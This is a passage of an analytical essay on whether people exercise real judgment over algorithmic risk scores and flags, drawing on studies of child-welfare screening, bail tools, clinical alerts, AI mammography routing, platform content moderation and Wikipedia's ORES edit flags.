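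Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The tool did not show which factors had produced a score, so workers developed their own theories about what raised it, and some made a game of guessing the number before it appeared. They knew that the tool predicted risk years ahead, whereas their own first concern was whether the child was safe now. Some also felt pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the tool too often.

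Guessing the score before seeing it is a poor substitute for an explanation, but it does require a worker to form a view first. Workers' knowledge of a family's circumstances also seems to have affected who was investigated. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The study's results on accuracy were more mixed, and a narrower gap doesn't by itself show that decisions were more accurate.

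In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, where teams of social workers discuss reports before deciding which to investigate. The teams saw scores for some reports but not others. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by roughly 30% and narrowed racial disparities in contact with child protection services. Such admissions are rare, so the true effect on them could be considerably smaller or larger.

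The improvement came from teams with the tool directing more of their investigations to children at greater risk of harm, whatever the algorithm had predicted for them, and not from closer adherence to the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that having a score let the teams concentrate on other important features of the allegation. If that is right, the score covered the family's administrative history, which freed the workers to think about what only they could assess. Measuring success by how often the teams followed the score would have missed this benefit.

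The tool may have helped there and not in Dane County because the social workers decided in a group and had a detailed allegation to discuss. Another possible reason is that an investigation can protect a child directly, while bail seems to change the behaviour of few defendants. A trial that gave judges more time, or social workers less, would help show which of these matters most.

### Freedom to depart and the quality of departures

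All these decision-makers had evidence of their own, which is the first condition of meaningful judgment, but some had little chance to use it. In Dane County, a hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes, the commissioner saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, and the lawyers usually received the printout only minutes before the session began. Kentucky's judges decided within a few minutes, over the phone, based on what an official told them.

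Judges and child-welfare workers could also depart from the risk score, and often did, which satisfies the second condition. They were less free to do so when a supervisor had to approve the departure or when a judge feared an election.

The fourth condition concerns the reasons people must give. Kentucky judges had to explain a decision to reject the recommendation, though two words were enough. In Dane County, when a prosecutor asked for something other than what the printout recommended, the commissioner would ask why. Neither arrangement required a comparable explanation from someone who agreed with the tool. Requiring reasons only for disagreement can make following the tool the easiest course, and it leaves no record of whether the people who agreed had thought about the case.

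The third condition is that people should depart from the tool's score mainly when it is wrong. Allegheny's hotline staff met this condition at least for scores based on faulty data. A minority of bail judges appear to have met it too, but most did not. Those judges' frequent overrides show that they were not simply following the score, although a judge can also override a score out of habit, fear of criticism or a mistaken belief about who is dangerous.

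In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that the judges who followed a risk tool least kept far more people in jail without reducing reoffending. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time, while 22% agreed more than 70%. Judges who departed from a recommendation often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, both already in the file. The judges who followed the recommendations most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

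## What do clinicians do with alerts?

A hospital alert often interrupts a doctor who is busy with something else, whereas a bail judge looks at a risk score because a decision is due. The alert may also concern a danger the doctor has already dealt with. When a doctor prescribes a medicine on a computer, for example, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines. If the order breaks a rule, a warning appears, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert, typically by choosing a reason from a list.

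Other alerts appear without any action by the doctor. Sepsis software recalculates each patient's risk every few minutes from the electronic record and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. A doctor who gets an alert may then have to go and examine the patient. Checking the output takes less effort in breast screening, because it appears on or beside an image that a radiologist was already going to read.

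### Overriding medication alerts

Most medication alerts come from fixed rules, not machine learning, but they provide plenty of evidence on how clinicians treat a flag. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

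| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges are so wide partly because each study used its own definition of "appropriate". In two studies in intensive care units, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but that doesn't make the standards comparable between studies.

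Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly reasonable, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals revise such alerts first. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

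When so few alerts are relevant, most overrides will be appropriate even if doctors don't read the alerts. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, 73 of them relevant, and a doctor overrides 90% without reading them. On average, about 834 of the 900 overrides, or 93%, will be appropriate, but the doctor will have dismissed 66 of the 73 relevant alerts. To find out whether doctors are exercising judgment, a hospital would have to compare how often they accept relevant alerts with how often they accept irrelevant ones.

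Doctors seem to do worse with warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, one of the studies in the review, reports that they overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts, and that only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. Prescribers who saw 20 alerts or fewer over three years overrode an average of 70%, while the 40 prescribers who saw more overrode 90.5%.

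Alert fatigue could explain that difference. Another possible explanation is that doctors who see many kidney alerts may treat more kidney patients and know when an exception is safe. But the most frequent overriders made slightly fewer appropriate overrides than the rest, which counts against this explanation. All five studies in the review that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

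### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, based on 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, it would have flagged patients in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

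Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis, if they assessed each patient once. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported a much higher figure from the same research, 109 evaluations per case, if staff respond to every high score and are looking for sepsis that will begin within four hours.

Moving the threshold would only have traded missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse. The underlying weakness was that the model ranked patients poorly. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it scored the first higher only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to Epic's having identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

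The model also relied partly on what doctors had already done. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which a doctor orders after suspecting an infection. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. An alert adds work but little information when the doctor already suspects sepsis. Staff in one health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which the commentary attributes to fatigue and workload as well as to the model's failings.

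Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It beat the first version in all four. To compare the hospitals fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

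| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case, looking 12 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A score of 30 means something different in Michigan, where the alert threshold is 14, than at Emory in Atlanta, where it is 37. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would face many more false alarms if they used Michigan's. A nurse who moved between the two could not tell from the score on the screen that its meaning had changed.

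At the rates in the table, Michigan's threshold would flag about 6,100 patients in the four months studied, or roughly 50 a day. About seven of those 50 would develop sepsis. The threshold would still miss around 540 cases, and that count is optimistic. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the analysis excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that met the definition before the model could produce a usable score. If those count as misses, the threshold catches about 42% of all cases.

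A model that looks accurate in an evaluation can also be a nuisance on the ward. Most evaluations count a patient as correctly flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold, and the median patient at Michigan received 93 scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) assessed the second version of Epic's model by patient and by individual score. By patient, the model ranked people correctly 86% of the time, and 14.5% of those it flagged had sepsis. By score, the figures fell to 62% and about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The score-level figures are closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score triggers an alert.

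Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced them for eight hours after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. The researchers suggest that a bedside nurse or a team meeting could sort the true alerts from the false ones, which would restore some human judgment but take more staff time. They did not measure whether the new model saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

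### TREWS and prompt responses

Clinicians responded much more often to TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how the developers tried to avoid false alarms. The software accounts for other illnesses that can resemble sepsis, and after clinicians gave feedback, one hospital's version was changed to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts, and of 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system caught 82% of sepsis cases.

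The 38% for TREWS isn't directly comparable with the 13% to 26% for Epic's second version. Clinicians confirmed the TREWS cases after seeing the alert, which may have made them more likely to diagnose sepsis, whereas the Epic evaluation applied a fixed definition to patients' records. Waiting for organ dysfunction also tends to make alerts more precise, but the warning comes later.

In a 2022 study of the same five hospitals, Adams and colleagues found that patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when confirmation came later or not at all. The difference was 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for other recorded factors.

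*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. An overstretched ward may be slower to confirm alerts and also slower to provide other care. Patients with confusing symptoms may be harder to diagnose and treat. Adjustment can remove such differences only if the records capture them. The study also compares fast and slow responses only among patients TREWS had flagged, so it can't show how many would have died without the system.

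Some randomised evidence exists for other systems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Only three of the review's 11 studies examined what happened in practice rather than accuracy alone. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and linked the alerts to a 19% lower risk of death. Sepsis alerts probably help, but how much any particular system helps is uncertain.

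TREWS also shows that hospitals can get clinicians to do more than dismiss an alert. It prompts them for an evaluation, which records whether they thought the patient had sepsis. If a hospital recorded only that staff had acknowledged an alert, it could not tell whether they had rejected it after consideration or dismissed it by reflex.

### Marks on mammograms

Radiologists have worked with computer flags for decades. Early computer-aided detection software marked suspicious spots on mammograms but didn't show how suspicious each one was. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which used images from 1996, found at least one mark on 64% of cases in a set made up mostly of healthy women. Radiologists were more likely to recall women for further tests when their images had marks. That doesn't prove the marks influenced the radiologists, because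 a radiologist may notice the same strange-looking patch that the software marks.

Studies of ordinary practice were disappointing. Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that after American screening centres adopted the software, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, summarises the same research as showing that radiologists found 34% more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more invasive ones. The 34% rise was not statistically significant. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms from more than 320,000 women, read with and without the marks, and found no improvement in accuracy.

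Hupse and colleagues tried a different design in 2013. They hid the computer's findings until a radiologist clicked on a spot that already looked suspicious, then showed a score for that spot. Radiologists did better with these scores than without help, while the usual marks brought no significant improvement. Choosing when to consult the computer may have helped because radiologists had to search the image first. The graded scores may also have helped, since a low score gave radiologists a reason to dismiss a spot that a mark would only have prompted them to inspect.

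A single rating can still mislead people badly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment, published in 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The screen showed a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

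| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital whose AI was usually right might not notice how much its junior staff depended on it. The experiment probably exaggerates the everyday danger. Suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, the answers had no consequences for patients, and the researchers did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions.

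*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included that comparison. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false. On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group made just 30 such readings in each condition, too few to conclude that very experienced readers are immune, especially since experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment often went wrong. Both results suggest that people need skill of their own to resist a wrong output. Hospitals may find that skill hard to maintain if trainees learn with the AI always on.

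### One radiologist or two

The largest success for AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this routine or to a version in which an AI first scored the scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that this cut readings by 44%.

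The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image. In the laboratory, people missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the computer's marks. The software labelled roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women screened in those scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

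*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% with standard double reading, while radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. That 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and even the upper end of that range was below this limit, so the new routine passed.

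The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the two groups had different numbers of known cancers. Screening found 338 of 420 in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the control group (73.8%). Randomly chosen groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Radiologists working with the AI must have found some that would otherwise have come to light after the two-year follow-up, or never. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade in situ type that is most likely to be harmless. Earlier detection is therefore the better explanation for most of the extra cancers, though some women may have had treatment they didn't need.

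The trial tested the routing, the visible score, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The routing alone is unlikely to have caused the extra detections, because it removed the second reader from more than nine in ten scans.

### Does routing preserve judgment or allocate it?

The scores sorted the women effectively. An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues shows where radiologists found cancers among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

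| AI score | Scans | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists kept some independence. Of the 490 women in this analysis whose scans the AI labelled extra high risk, they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They gave the other 301 the all-clear, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. If they had recalled everyone with this label, false alarms would have risen sharply. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need to have the final say. Judging those 301 decisions would also require knowing how many of the women were later found to have cancer.

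MASAI's designers also wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They hoped for a "beneficial bias", in which knowing that cancer is rare among low scores and common among high ones would lead radiologists to recall fewer healthy women and miss fewer cancers. This deliberately applies the earlier calculation about rare targets. At the rates in the table, a radiologist following Bayes' rule would need evidence nearly 400 times as strong to recall a woman with a score of 1 to 7 as to recall one with a score of 10.

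That reasoning works only for evidence the AI hasn't already used. The AI has analyzed the same image, so a visible lump may already be the reason for a score of 10, and a radiologist who adds the lump to the score would be counting it twice. Symptoms that a woman reports are new information, and they were part of what people contributed when the AI's score was lower. Among scans scoring 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls (26%) followed reported symptoms, compared with 11 of 416 (3%) among those scoring 10.

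Routing therefore preserves a radiologist's judgment about each scan, but it lets the AI decide who gets a second reader, which used to follow a fixed rule. No radiologist reviews that decision case by case. The decision may well be a good one, since a second reader is far more useful in a group where one scan in 14 shows cancer than in a group where one in 5,000 does. But if a woman has a score of 9 and her only reader overlooks a tumour, she has lost the second reader who might have spotted it, and nobody involved in her care decided that she should have only one.

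At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the remaining radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading low-scoring scans (1 to 7) to find one cancer. People search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing, and seeing a low score before they begin reinforces that expectation. The researchers saw no damaging automation bias in the interim results, but warn that radiologists could rely on the AI more once they consider it safe.

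*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. Any scan the AI scored above its threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This protects the radiologists' independence much better than MASAI's visible scores, but they still have to do all the initial readings. With radiologists in short supply, health services have a strong reason to prefer MASAI's approach. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

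The choice of software version will affect which scans get a second reader. Under the MASAI trial's rule, scans that score 10 go to two radiologists and the rest go to one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the trial's version with a newer one on Norwegian data. The share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, so more of them would get a second reader. The share barely changed for interval cancers, those that had escaped screening, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. More than half of those scans would still go to a single reader.

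## What do content moderators do with flagged items?

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist read every scan, whatever its score. Large websites receive too many posts for people to review them all, so software determines which ones a person sees. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, programs called classifiers score each post, and the scores help determine whether it stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's decisions, describes this process in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post automatically when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and it ranks less certain cases for people to review.

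Meta orders its queue by how harmful a post could be, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A post may be at the top only because it is spreading quickly, so a reviewer can't assume that it probably breaks the rules.

Staffing limits how far down the queue reviewers get. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models a queue in which M moderators each review r posts an hour for h hours, k people review each post, and users publish V posts. The share that people review is then

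M × r × h / (k × V).

Suppose users publish 10 million posts a day, and 200 moderators each review 60 posts an hour for seven hours, with two moderators checking each post (the figures are invented). The moderators then review 42,000 posts a day, or 0.42% of the total, and each spends a minute per post. Giving them two minutes would halve the share they review. They would still have many merely offensive posts to separate from hateful ones, because in the study's data, 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but not hateful.

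Meta gives its reviewers a standard layout that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, summarises an Oversight Board case in which two reviewers wrongly removed a post that Meta's rules allowed as reporting. Meta could not explain why, because moderators record only which rule a post breaks. This does not meet the fourth condition of meaningful judgment, that people can state their reasons. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says that reviewers' decisions also train the classifier, so a reviewer who approves a mistaken flag may help to reproduce the mistake.

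### Coloured dots on Wikipedia

The best evidence on how people respond to these flags comes from Wikipedia, which publishes its editing history. Volunteers there check each other's edits and can undo, or "revert", them. A machine-learning model called ORES estimates the probability that each edit is damaging, and a tool called RCFilters puts a coloured dot beside suspicious edits in the list of recent changes. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". RCFilters gives no reason for a dot, but a volunteer can open the edit and look up whether it is right, as participants in the fact-checking experiment could.

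TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of the dots. They compared edits whose scores fell within 0.03 of a threshold on either side, much as Albright compared Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points. Comparing all flagged and unflagged edits would not isolate that effect, because flagged edits are worse on average. Without the dots, the revert rate should rise smoothly with the score, so a sudden jump at the threshold is probably the effect of the dot.

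The table gives the study's approximate estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Threshold | Reverted just below it | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |

At the lowest threshold, a flag tripled an edit's chance of being reverted. Volunteers still left 83% of the edits just above that threshold in place, so they were not treating the flag as an instruction to revert. The result for the highest threshold is less reliable, because some language editions have bots that automatically revert edits above it. Edits just below that threshold are also flagged with an orange dot, so the jump in reverts there measures the effect of changing the dot's colour to red.

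### More attention or more suspicion?

A volunteer has to notice an edit before reverting it, and a flag can affect both steps:

share reverted = share examined × share of examined edits that volunteers revert.

Suppose volunteers revert 34% of the edits they examine near the lowest threshold, flagged or not. The jump in the share of edits reverted, from 5.6% to 17%, would then mean that they examined about 16% of the unflagged edits and 50% of the flagged ones. If they instead examine half of the edits in both groups, the same jump would mean that they reverted 11% of the unflagged edits they examined and 34% of the flagged ones, although the edits were equally good.

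A flag can affect which edits people look at, or it can change their verdict on an edit they are already looking at. The study recorded reverts but not which edits people opened, so it can't separate the two effects, and both probably contributed. Someone who opens a flagged edit expects to find damage, much as someone searching for a rare target expects not to find one. The difference matters to a designer who wants to protect human judgment, because a tool that only shows people more damaging edits is working as intended.

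### Whose edits volunteers revert

The list of recent changes also shows whether an editor has an account. Wikipedia volunteers have long been suspicious of editors without one, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues wanted to know whether flags would make volunteers rely less on that clue.

| Threshold and editor | Reverted just below it | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
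| Maybe damaging, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. Registered editors often escaped scrutiny without a flag, and the flag drew attention to them. The gap narrowed because volunteers reverted many more edits by registered editors, though they also reverted more by unregistered editors. At the highest threshold, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors.

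Equal revert rates would not prove fair treatment either. ORES overestimates the damage done by unregistered editors, so at any given score their edits are better, on average, than those of registered editors. Reverting both groups at the same rate would still be too harsh on unregistered editors.

The opposite happened with a second sign of a newcomer, the lack of a user page (a profile that most committed editors create). At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. Here the flag seems to have added to the suspicion of newcomers instead of replacing it. The study suggests that volunteers may not have been especially suspicious of people without user pages to begin with, and that bias in ORES could explain part of the difference. Neither explanation is certain,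 because the study could not randomly assign user pages or accounts.

### Why other editors undid fewer reverts

TeBlunthuis and colleagues judged whether reverts were deserved by counting how often a third editor undid them. For edits by unregistered users, the share of reverts undone fell from 3.08% just below the "likely damaging" threshold to 2.81% just above it, and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the highest threshold. They found no clear change at the lowest threshold, or for registered editors without user pages.

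They interpret the fall as evidence that flags help volunteers revert the right edits. But the third editor may have seen the same dot and been less willing to defend a flagged edit, in which case the volunteers would agree more without being right more often. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem on commercial platforms. If the automated system, the second reviewer and the auditor all misapply a rule in the same way, reversals fall and the error stays hidden. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need people to assess a sample of the reverted edits without seeing the flags.

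Even if the first reading is correct, flags may lead to more wrong reverts in total. The estimates imply that, of every 1,000 edits by unregistered users near the "likely damaging" threshold, editors revert about 335 without a flag and about 502 with one. Other editors then undo about ten of the 335 reverts and about 14 of the 502. The share of reverts undone is smaller with the flag, but more people lose an edit that another editor thought worth restoring.

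### Smaller effects in a second study

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same method to four million edits in 17 language editions and found much smaller effects. The red flag raised the revert rate by about 3 percentage points overall. The yellow flag, which had tripled the revert rate in the first study, made almost no difference in medium-sized and large communities.

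The pattern was reversed in small communities, those with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month. The yellow flag raised their revert rate by about 2.4 points, while the red flag had no detectable effect. Wang and Zhu suggest that large communities use the tool to remove the worst vandalism quickly, while small ones try to catch anything that might be harmful. They recommend letting moderators choose their own threshold, as some hospital teams do with alerts.

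Flags also had less effect on articles that many people were already editing. The yellow flag raised reverts by about half a point on the least active articles and had no detectable effect on the others. That supports the attention explanation, since a flag adds little when people are already watching the page. However, the red flag raised reverts by about 2.3 points even on the busiest articles, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

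The effect on fairness also depended on the size of the community. Yellow flags reduced the difference in treatment between registered and unregistered editors in small communities, increased it in medium-sized ones and did not detectably change it in large ones.

It is unclear why the two studies' results differ so much, even though both examined the same tool over much the same period. One possible reason is that Wikipedia changed its thresholds over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues matched each edit to the threshold in force at the time, while Wang and Zhu describe thresholds that vary by language and filter but not by date. If Wang and Zhu measured some edits against an outdated threshold, a real jump would look smaller in their results. Both studies show that flags can change what volunteers revert, but it is uncertain how large the effect is and which colour matters most.

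### When no person reviews the flag

On commercial platforms, many flagged posts never reach a moderator. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without a person reviewing it first, which would be about 105 million items.

A platform can also quickly change which posts it removes automatically and which it sends to human reviewers. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board says this led to drastic removal of posts that broke no rule. In one case, Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital based on a classifier score alone, and relied on the classifier again to reject the user's appeal.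 Meta had still not restored the old thresholds by the time of the Board's ruling, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*.

Changes to moderation software can also leave more decisions to people. After Meta's software removed a Brazilian breast-cancer awareness post for nudity, the company improved how it recognised such images. In 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. That figure doesn't show how many the reviewers kept up.

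Human reviewers also make mistakes, and automation can multiply them. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and the system then removed copies of it across the platform. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 98% of the appeals, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

### What happens when a moderator does look

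Few studies show what paid reviewers do when they see an AI's findings. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) offers similar evidence, although its five reviewers were checking AI-generated video ads for defects rather than moderating a social network. They accepted 75% of the AI's findings about errors in how the ads showed the product. When other people labelled ads without seeing the AI's output, only 46% of such findings matched their labels. If the same share was correct in the main review, the reviewers accepted at least 29 wrong findings for every 100 the AI made. But the study had no independent labels for that review, so it could not measure how much the reviewers over-trusted the AI.

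The AI's findings also seem to have made the reviewers' judgments more alike. One of the five reviewers and a newcomer who had not worked on the ads later checked 60 of them with the findings hidden, and the reviewer marked far fewer scenes as defective than the newcomer did. With the findings visible, the same reviewer had marked 59% of scenes as defective on ads that colleagues also reviewed, close to the colleagues' 64%. This consistency doesn't show that the reviewers were right, because they would also agree if they all accepted the same wrong findings.

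Appeals are another way to check moderators' work, but *Accounting for Trust and Safety* explains that they can only disprove a claim about quality, not establish how good the moderation is. Suppose a platform says that 99% of its million removals were correct, which allows for 10,000 mistakes. If it accepts that 15,000 of them were wrong on appeal, the claim is false. If it accepts only 3,000, the claim may still be false, because many people with a good case never appeal.

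Users who appeal can also supply information that isn't in the post. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate-speech removals, and eight in ten of the people appealing used a new option to explain their post. A third of those said it was a joke, and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. Some were surely making excuses, but a reviewer who sees only the post may be unable to tell what its author meant.

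### What platforms don't publish

Meta is handing more of the review itself to AI. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of the review of some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta (2026) says people will still make the most consequential decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta also describes an AI that recognised an account takeover from a new login location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer. A moderator who received only a flag for that account would struggle to check whether the flag was right.

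Meta and its staff give conflicting accounts of how well its AI moderates content. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and that "skeleton teams" are left to deal with the errors. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average results can improve while results in some languages get worse. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, had already urged the company to publish its tests and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

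European law requires some disclosure, and the European Commission says platforms' annual reports should include the error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026. But a classifier's error rate doesn't show what reviewers do with its flags. As with hospital alerts, showing that would require separate figures for how often reviewers accept correct flags and how often they accept wrong ones. Meta's description of its review queue gives neither figure, nor the thresholds for sending items to the queue. There is too little public evidence to tell whether Meta's moderators correct the classifier's mistakes or mostly confirm its flags.

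## Does a shortlist leave the choice to the person?

A recruiter who receives a shortlist can't see who is missing from it. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and software shortlists five of them. The recruiter can hire any of the five or reject them all, but can't hire any of the other 195. If the recruiter hires one, the software has cut the field by a factor of 40 and the recruiter by a factor of five.

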